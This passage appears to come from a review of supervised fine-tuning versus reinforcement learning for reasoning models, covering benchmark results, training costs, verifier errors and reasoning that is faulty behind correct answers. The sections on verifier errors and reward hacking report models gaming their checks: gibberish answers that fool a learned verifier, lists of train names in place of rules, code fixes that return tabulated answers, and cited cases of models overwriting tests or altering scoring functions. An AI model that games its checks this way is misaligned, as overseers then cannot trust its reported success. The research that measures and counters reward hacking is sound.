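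| Benchmark | QwQ-32B-Preview | RL on the 32B model | SFT on R1's solutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 50.0% | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 83.3% |
| MATH | 90.6% | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 54.5% | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 41.9% | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The SFT model scored higher than the RL model on every benchmark. A smaller 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same solutions scored 55.5% on AIME 2024, which was also higher than the 32-billion-parameter RL model, but it scored lower on science and programming.

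DeepSeek concluded that distilling a powerful model into a smaller one is economical and works very well, while RL on the smaller model takes enormous computing power and may still do worse than distillation. It also concluded that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale RL.

These conclusions are compatible, because R1 had itself learned through RL. As in other comparisons with distillation, only the SFT run drew on a stronger model's knowledge. DeepSeek's RL run also may not have been the best possible. Verma notes that DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, reportedly beat R1-Zero's result on AIME with half as many steps, while a plain GRPO baseline scored far lower and collapsed. Still, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) concludes from a review of the field that distillation often beats direct RL on small models.

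### Comparisons on the same problems

In several studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers trained models with both methods on the same problems, or on problems from the same source. Which method did better varied between studies, and much of the variation seems to come from how capable the model was before this training and who wrote the solutions.

*CEDAR-GRPO* reports results that favour RL. It studies abductive reasoning, which means finding the best explanation for a set of observations, such as identifying the culprit in a murder mystery. The training pool had only 2,400 examples, and the tests covered 11 other tasks, most of them similar, so they measure some transfer as well as learning. The table gives the average change from the starting model, in percentage points.

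| Training | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT on synthetic rationales | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| RL on correct answers | +5.9 | +3.8 |
| RL on correct answers, general reasoning problems instead | −0.8 | −1.7 |

Much of the 7-billion-parameter model's average gain came from one task, the murder mysteries, where RL raised its score from 26.4% to 56.4%. Without that task, its average gain would be 1.1 points. The smaller model's gain was spread more evenly across tasks and would still be 4.4 points. The last row shows that the choice of training problems mattered at least as much as the choice between SFT and RL.

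RL also outperformed SFT in *Vero* (2026), an open recipe for reasoning about images. The model scored 52.4 before training, 52.8 after SFT and 57.2 after RL. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) compared RL, using a 20-billion-parameter model as verifier, with SFT on the outputs of a 120-billion-parameter model. SFT made the trained model worse at mathematics, even though its training data came from the stronger model.

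Yu, He and colleagues (2025) report results more favourable to SFT in *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They also trained models that accept images. They used about 50,000 solutions for SFT and about 30,000 problems from the same source for RL. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems with images, starting with the weakest model. The DAPO method skips groups of attempts that are all right or all wrong.

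| Model | Before | SFT | GRPO | DAPO | SFT, then DAPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3% | 33.0% | 31.4% | 31.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1% | 47.7% | 45.7% | 47.0% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5% | 49.6% | 47.8% | 49.7% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9% | 53.6% | 54.2% | 56.0% | 55.9% |

SFT did better than GRPO on the three weaker models and worse on the strongest. Yu, He and colleagues explain that a weak model gets most problems wrong, so GRPO has few correct attempts to compare with wrong ones. This is plausible, but SFT may also have lost its lead partly because the strongest model had less to learn from the solutions. They came from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a 32-billion-parameter version of it. Both were far better than the weakest model, but one of them was the same model as the strongest.

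SFT also needed fewer problems, doing about as well with 2,000 solutions as GRPO did with 20,000 problems. Beyond 10,000 problems, GRPO kept improving while SFT levelled off or got slightly worse.

*DeReason* (2026) found a similar advantage for SFT when training a small base model on science and technology problems. Both methods used the same problems, and RL struggled to match SFT even as the number of problems grew. The paper argues that imitating even moderately good solutions gives a stronger signal than searching for them through noisy exploration. It also suggests that outcome rewards alone cannot supply the broad knowledge that science questions require. This makes sense because a reward can indicate that an answer about a chemical reaction is wrong, but not which reagent is right.

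When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on a small, fixed set of its own correct solutions rather than a stronger teacher's, accuracy rose from 64.0% to 74.7% on the training problems but hardly changed on new ones. RL raised accuracy substantially on both. SFT had mostly taught the model the answers to the training problems.

These results suggest that SFT is the better choice when the model is weak and the solutions come from a much stronger model. RL has the advantage when the model can already solve many of the problems, or when the available solutions are no better than its own.

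### What each method costs

For reinforcement learning on reasoning, DeepSeek used about 80,000 problems with checkable answers in mathematics, programming, science and logic. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. Programming problems often lack a complete set of tests, so for one collection DeepSeek had a language model write programs to generate them. DeepSeek then discarded tests that known correct solutions failed and selected those that caught known incorrect solutions.

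DeepSeek also tried step-level supervision and decided that the benefits did not justify the extra computation. It found steps hard to define in general reasoning and hard to check automatically, and it expected the model being trained to exploit any network that scored them.

**Computing power.** DeepSeek reports these costs, at an assumed rental price of 2 dollars per GPU hour. They don't include pretraining the base model.

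| Stage | GPU hours | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the SFT data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

R1-Zero's attempts cost about 4 cents each, including the updates. In the RL run on the 32-billion-parameter model, the model had to generate more than 5 million attempts before learning from them. The SFT run made two or three passes through 800,000 existing examples. DeepSeek used the same examples to train six models, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, whereas attempts in an RL run are on-policy only for the model that generated them, and only briefly.

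The low cost of distillation leaves out the training of the teacher, but that cost matters much less when spread over many students.

The correctness scores for all of R1-Zero's attempts contain at most 5.3 million bits, while the 800,000 supervised fine-tuning examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens. Even if a model learns little about reasoning from most of those tokens, the difference helps to explain how training on 2,000 solutions could match training on 20,000 problems in the experiments by Yu, He and colleagues.

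SFT is fairly predictable, while RL runs can fail in ways that the reward does not show. In one of Verma's runs, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When he used RL to train a 14-billion-parameter model on real software bugs, the model first collapsed. He tried several times to stabilise training, but the model learned nothing in the stable runs, and he turned to on-policy distillation.

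Yu, He and colleagues saw rewards rise while test accuracy improved and then declined, in runs with 5,000 and 10,000 problems. They call this reward hacking, but they report no verifier errors, and overfitting to a small set of problems would produce the same pattern. Starting with SFT reduced the effect.

### Why SFT usually comes first

The most common order is SFT and then RL, mainly because RL needs some successful attempts to start from. SFT also teaches the answer format, so the verifier can parse the answers. In experiments by Yu, He and colleagues, running SFT before DAPO added 7.0 points for the weakest model and nothing for the strongest, which could already produce enough successful attempts.

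DeepSeek also wanted R1 to be more pleasant to use than R1-Zero. The next table shows the stages of R1's development. Stages 1 and 3 both started afresh from DeepSeek-V3-Base.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Zero (RL only) | 77.9% | 75.8% | 46.6% |
| 1. SFT on a few thousand solutions | 59.0% | 66.1% | 71.7% |
| 2. RL on reasoning | 74.0% | 70.7% | 72.0% |
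| 3. SFT on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 71.2% | 78.1% |
| 4. RL on reasoning and general requests (R1) | 79.8% | 71.5% | 83.3% |

*DeepSeek-R1* describes the 59.0% as a partial loss of reasoning ability compared with R1-Zero. But the base model had scored 15.6%, so training on a few thousand solutions closed about 70% of the gap to R1-Zero. Stage 3 closed the rest with SFT alone, so SFT matched RL in competition mathematics at equal model size. However, both sets of solutions depended on RL. People and another model rewrote R1-Zero's solutions in a more readable style to make the first set, and most of the second set came from the model at the end of stage 2.

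R1 never regained R1-Zero's score on the science questions, and it scored well below R1-Zero on a set of Chinese competition problems (78.8% against 88.1%). SFT may have narrowed what the later RL could find, as DeepSeek had feared. Other differences could also be responsible. The later RL stages included a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered programming performance in a separate test, and R1's training used less than half as much computing power in total as R1-Zero's.

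The evidence is clearer that too much SFT can leave RL with little to learn from. GRPO learns by comparing attempts at the same problem, so it learns nothing from a group that is all right or all wrong. Suppose two models both get 70% of answers right. One has a 70% chance on every problem, so only about 6% of its groups of eight attempts are all right or all wrong, and GRPO can learn from the rest. The other always solves seven problems out of ten and always fails the other three, so GRPO can't learn from any of its groups.

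Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found a result close to the second case. They created 1,877 tasks in which a model diagnoses why another model's training failed, ran SFT to completion and then added 60 steps of GRPO. Accuracy rose by 0.22 points on similar tasks (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.51) and by 0.33 points on less familiar ones (0.02 to 0.68). Most of the errors left after SFT were identical from one attempt to the next. The whole study cost $8.69 in computing power, and its 60 steps were far fewer than R1-Zero's 10,400, so a longer run might have produced larger gains.

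Earlier studies cited by Yu, He and colleagues also found conflicts between SFT and RL in models that accept images. In one, extensive SFT seemed to weaken later RL. In another, SFT gave better results on difficult tasks, but RL alone did best overall. Chu and colleagues also had RL runs fail after excessive SFT. It therefore seems sensible to stop SFT once the model succeeds reasonably often, while its attempts still vary.

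RL also needs SFT for tasks that have no reliable verifier, such as writing and open-ended questions. For these, DeepSeek relied on SFT data checked by people. It also used a reward model trained on preferences, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of stage 4, because longer training led the language model to exploit the reward model. In one such run, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

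Open models differ in how they use SFT and RL. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Phi-4-reasoning, which Microsoft trained with SFT on selected solutions, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which adds outcome-based RL. OpenAI also used RL to train the chains of thought of its gpt-oss models, while other developers released models trained only with SFT on carefully checked data. Among the 2026 recipes, *Vero* applies RL to existing vision-language models, and *DeReason* keeps SFT and RL as separate stages and uses problem difficulty to plan the training.

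## Faulty reasoning that a correct answer hides

The accuracy figures so far mostly measure whether final answers are correct, and outcome-based RL rewards the same thing. In the pens problem, attempt D contained two mistakes that cancelled out, so it still earned full reward. Verifiers also sometimes mark wrong answers as correct. Both problems can occur in training without step-level supervision, and the harm depends on how often unsound work earns a reward and whether training makes such work more common.

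### The comparison from 2022

Uesato and colleagues measured faulty reasoning behind correct answers on GSM8K, using a 70-billion-parameter model. Their final-answer RL was the STaR loop with 96 solutions per problem, starting from a model with five worked examples in its prompt. The SFT model was trained on the dataset's human solutions. Human raters then looked for mistakes in 200 solutions from each model, all of which had reached the right answer.

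Each system in the table picks one of 96 samples, by majority vote or with a reward model. The outcome reward model was trained only on whether final answers were right, and the step reward model was trained on human labels of steps.

| Training | Sample chosen by | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RL on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
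| SFT on human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| SFT, then RL on final answers | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| RL on final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| SFT on human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| SFT on human solutions | Step reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| RL on the outcome reward model's scores | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| SFT, then RL on the outcome reward model's scores | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
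| SFT, then RL on the step reward model's scores | Step reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

With majority voting, the RL and SFT models got about the same share of answers wrong, although RL used one to four tokens of supervision per problem and SFT used hundreds. But faulty reasoning was nearly twice as common among the RL model's correct answers as among the SFT model's. One problem was to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he uses six a day. The RL model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" but still gave the correct answer, 12.

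The raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake. The error rates were 7.9% for RL and 4.8% for SFT if both raters had to find a mistake, and 31.7% and 18.0% if one rater was enough. SFT had the lower rate either way, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

The outcome reward model closed much of the gap without step labels. After each step, it estimates the chance that the solution will end in the right answer. Its estimates agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for the model than working out the answer and comparing it with the solution's. When they used the model's scores to choose which solutions to train on, faulty reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads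 to a right answer.

"Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback" gives several safety reasons for supervising the steps as well as the answer. A simple check can filter out wrong answers, but it can't detect bad reasoning behind right ones, which matters if the model is teaching a student. Rewarding steps that people understand also makes training less likely to settle on strategies nobody can follow. Finally, the paper argues that step-level feedback can remove an incentive for tampering. An assistant rewarded for users' total satisfaction could learn to steer them towards preferences that are easy to satisfy, but it gains nothing from doing so if people rate each action by itself. The paper's experiments on GSM8K could not test this last argument, and step-level supervision requires someone who understands the task well enough to judge the steps.

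### Whether RL makes reasoning sounder

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that rewarding answers improves reasoning anyway. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, $\beta$ the same chance for unsound reasoning, and $p_c$ the share of attempts with sound reasoning. In large groups, the average GRPO advantages are

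$$A_{\text{sound}} = \frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{unsound}} = -\frac{p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$, training makes sound reasoning more likely on average.

The theorem treats all unsound reasoning as one group, so it does not rule out training that reinforces a particular flawed shortcut. Suppose half of the attempts are sound, with $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.3$. The average reward is 0.6, and the average advantage is +0.61 for sound attempts and −0.61 for unsound ones. But a flawed shortcut that gives the right answer 80% of the time has an average advantage of +0.41, so training reinforces it. Once the average reward rises above 0.8, training starts to discourage the shortcut. A shortcut that always works on a problem, like the one in attempt D, never earns less than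 the average reward. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can reinforce flawed habits that lead to right answers.

They also tested models with a stricter version of pass@k, which counts an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its RL-trained version on competition problems. Under the strict version, the RL model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Some of the base model's success at large $k$ therefore came from flawed solutions, although Yue and colleagues took that success as evidence that it already had the necessary reasoning.

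The benefit of RL was less apparent on MATH problems, and RL brought no improvement on a benchmark with many physics questions. The solutions were also judged by an 8-billion-parameter language model. Wen and colleagues ran it several times per solution and checked some difficult cases by hand, but it could still favour the thorough style of RL-trained models. In their own training run, the model learned to answer most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still had flawed reasoning.

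Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied the flawed reasoning behind correct answers in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on final answers. Common flaws included dividing by a quantity without checking that it isn't zero, and declaring a general rule after testing a few cases. Another flaw is the "miracle step", where the correct result appears after working that doesn't lead to it.

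Many of these miracle steps probably come from remembered answers. Mang and colleagues had the model answer without reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them 83% of the time for problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for problems with other flaws. An outcome reward gives the same reward to a remembered answer as to a derived one.

Larger models also gave right answers with faulty reasoning, but less often. Mang and colleagues selected 32 problems on which all of the small model's right answers had faulty reasoning. On these problems, the reasoning was faulty in 4 of 29 right answers from GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini, both 2025 models. These rates are higher than they would be on ordinary problems because of how the problems were selected.

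A model can also give better answers without getting better at representing its own mistakes. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RL improves behaviour by changing the distribution of final outputs, and that it does not change the internal representations of arithmetic errors.

### When the answer does not depend on the reasoning

Reasoning can also be correct and have no influence on the answer, which makes it useless for checking how the model reached its conclusion. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measure this by cutting the reasoning off early and asking for the answer. If $p_k$ is the probability of the model's answer after the first $k$ of $T$ reasoning tokens, the causal importance of the reasoning is

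$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where JS is a symmetric relative of KL divergence, applied here to the two probabilities. A score near zero means that the model was about as sure of its answer at the start as at the end. Their second measure, sufficiency, asks whether another model reaches the same answer from the reasoning alone as it does from the reasoning plus the question. Before this test, they delete any statement of the answer from the reasoning.

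Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with outcome rewards on each of 40 puzzle-like tasks. The causal importance of the model's reasoning to its answers fell on 19 tasks, and the sufficiency of that reasoning for reaching an answer fell on 17. Both measures improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points.

Reasoning can be useful even when it scores low. If a model works out the answer halfway through its response and then checks it, the checking adds nothing to the score. But the team also trained models to answer the same tasks without reasoning. On tasks where both measures ended up low, direct answers were about as accurate as reasoned ones, differing by about 5 points on average. On the other tasks, reasoning gave an 18-point advantage. RL apparently left the reasoning unused mostly on tasks where the model didn't need it.

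A small amount of SFT before RL helped a lot. The team chose eight tasks with scores near zero and first fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by o3-mini, without the final answers. With no SFT, sufficiency fell below 0.1 during RL and accuracy levelled off at about 30%. With 512 examples, sufficiency reached about 0.75, and accuracy ended at roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of examples. Two examples were enough to stop sufficiency from collapsing.

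A reward for the final answer also does not train a model to write readably. R1-Zero, for example, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning.

### How often verifiers make mistakes

Even the check on the answer can be wrong. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe a verifier by two numbers, the share of right attempts it passes (TPR) and the share of wrong attempts it passes (FPR). If $p$ is the share of wrong attempts, then under GRPO it changes as

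$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2, \qquad J = \mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If right attempts pass more often than wrong ones, $J$ is positive and the wrong attempts gradually disappear. Errors only slow this down. If $J$ is negative, training makes the model worse. Experiments in which the team added random errors to the scores of Python programs showed the same switch at $J = 0$. Wen and colleagues' theorem has the same form, because a check on the answer is an imperfect check on the reasoning, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as its two pass rates.

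Random verifier errors seem to be fairly harmless. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short programming tasks and found that verifier error rates of up to 20% lowered its score by less than one point, although their confidence intervals include larger losses.

Real verifiers make the same mistakes every time, and the type of mistake depends on the task. In mathematics, they mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested programs that compare answers by fixed rules. More than 99% of the answers these programs accepted were right, but they rejected about 14% of correct answers, for instance because "3 hours" did not match "180 minutes". Having a small language model recheck the rejected answers raised the RL-trained model's average score on six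 benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3%.

Incorrect code often passes its tests. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had language models try to write false fixes for 49 real software bugs. With the stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, a fix that behaved differently from the correct one passed the tests for 58% of the bugs. Some of those differences are harmless, but for 22% of the bugs, the difference appeared on a case that the bug report described.

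It is less clear how much such gaps harm training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python tasks, using either the original tests (about three per task) or a larger set of about 105 per task. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points, and about 48% of the programs that passed them but failed the larger set were actually wrong. Yet the two versions of the model scored only 0.2 points apart on new tasks, and Zhang estimates that the true difference is likely below 0.75 points.

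The model already wrote the same wrong programs before training, and they did not become more common during training, so the model was probably not learning to exploit the tests. But the runs lasted only 400 updates, and a larger model could find more ways to exploit them.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes how this can develop when a wrong response passes the verifier. Rewarding that response makes it more common, so the average reward can rise while real performance falls.

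A small example shows why this can happen late in training. Suppose 50% of attempts are correct and the verifier accepts 80% of those. Another 10% use an exploit that always passes, and the remaining 40% are wrong and always fail. The average reward is 0.5, so correct attempts and exploits both become more common at first, while failures become rarer. Once the failures are nearly gone, the exploit still receives a reward of 1 and a correct attempt receives 0.8 on average, so the exploit starts to replace correct work. With enough training, the reward approaches 1 and accuracy approaches zero. In Rad and colleagues' formula, $J$ starts at a favorable 0.6 but falls as the exploit makes up a growing share of the wrong attempts.

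Huang and colleagues saw a late collapse of this kind. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, which made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers, and then used it to recheck rejected answers during RL. After about 450 rounds, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the trained model's answers fell steeply. The model had begun to answer with a lone "{" or long strings of gibberish, much as in the run Karpathy described. A similar run did not collapse this way when the verifier gave only a verdict, without writing out its reasoning first.

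Exploits can also look like sensible answers. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones, such as "eastbound trains carry a red car". Some models listed the eastbound trains by name instead, which satisfies a verifier that only checks whether each train gets the right label. To catch this, the team renamed all the trains and checked the same answer again, since a real rule still works after the renaming and a list doesn't.

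The GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, which were trained with verifiable rewards, produced such lists. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which Helff and colleagues class as trained without such rewards, never did. GPT-5-mini produced none at its lowest reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. These models differ in many other ways, so more convincing evidence comes from an experiment in which the team trained two copies of one base model, changing only the verifier. The copy trained with the ordinary check increasingly gave answers that failed after renaming, while the copy trained with the renamed check hardly ever did.

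AI companies have reported more blatant cases in their own models. Helff and colleagues cite papers, including one from OpenAI, about models that overwrote tests, altered scoring functions or ended programs early to get a passing score. Rajan cites a 2025 paper from Anthropic, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, as evidence that models that learn reward hacking in real coding environments can start to misbehave in other ways.

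### Learning from weak supervision

Good verifiers may be hardest to build for the tasks where models most need to improve. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (April 2026), Rahman, Shen and colleagues tested RL with very few problems, with wrong stored answers, and with no stored answers. They found that a model's success depended on whether its reasoning supported its answers. They call this property faithfulness and used a language model to judge it.

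A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on only eight mathematics problems reached nearly its highest reward after 55 updates, and by then its accuracy on MATH problems had risen by 10.8 points. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with extra mathematical pretraining took 302 updates to do the same and gained 29.7 points. The Llama model's attempts were more varied, so a lack of exploration does not explain the difference. Its right answers more often came with reasoning that didn't justify them, which suggests that it was memorising the eight answers.

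The team then replaced some stored answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept improving at mathematics and science even with 70% of the answers replaced, while Llama models did worse once 50% were replaced. Rewarding a model for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts helped only the Qwen models with extra mathematical pretraining. Rewarding confidence led to collapse in every setting.

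Rahman and colleagues tested whether improving a model's reasoning before RL would help. They fine-tuned a Llama base model on 43,500 mathematics problems, using either full reasoning or final solutions only. When RL then used just eight problems, or used majority votes as the answers, it brought substantial gains only after SFT on full reasoning. When 70% of the answers used in RL were wrong, the model also needed further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Combining this pretraining with SFT on full reasoning worked best in all three settings.

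This is good evidence for running SFT on detailed reasoning before RL, but less clear evidence that faithfulness is why it helps, because the same SFT also taught the model to write longer solutions and gave it about four times as many training tokens. On science and graph problems, the variety of a model's faithful solutions distinguished the models that learned well from those that didn't, while faithfulness alone did not.

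### Problems with imitating or scoring the steps

Imitation does not guarantee sound reasoning either. SFT trains a model to reproduce both the working and the answer, but the loss does not require the answer to depend on the working. A model could therefore learn to write convincing steps and still get its answer from memory. The student that picked up the length of its teacher's solutions but not their quality suggests that imitation can teach a model to write what looks like reasoning without teaching it to reason well. Even in Uesato and colleagues' SFT model, 11.4% of the correct answers had faulty reasoning.

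SFT data can also contain reward hacks, because developers often select solutions with the same kind of verifier that RL uses. Rajan examined 873 bug fixes that had passed their tests and been used to fine-tune an open coding model. A language model reviewer judged 6.9% of them to be wrong. One fix detected the random numbers used by the tests and returned answers from a prepared table. SFT on such data trains the model to imitate the exploit directly.

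Scoring the steps can work better than scoring only answers. Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a marking scheme for each problem and trained a 4-billion-parameter model to grade whole solutions with it. RL with these grades led to 50 miracle steps, compared with 175 for RL on final answers. On AIME 2024, the share of problems with at least one fully correct solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Gemini also judged these results, though human checks found no bias towards the new method.

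But a model can exploit a step-level grader too. Of the solutions that received full marks from Mang and colleagues' grader, 17.6% still had faulty reasoning, so training could favour the kinds of mistakes the grader misses. An existing step-level reward model was much worse at detecting such solutions, scoring 0.38 compared with the new grader's 0.69, where 1 is perfect detection.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues faced a similar problem when they added their sufficiency measure to the reward. A model could score well by copying the question into its reasoning, because the second model would then not need to see the question. They therefore also tested the trained models with a stricter measure that removes any restatement of the question. Sufficiency still improved, so the models in this experiment had not simply learned to repeat the question. Accuracy stayed about the same as with outcome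 rewards alone.
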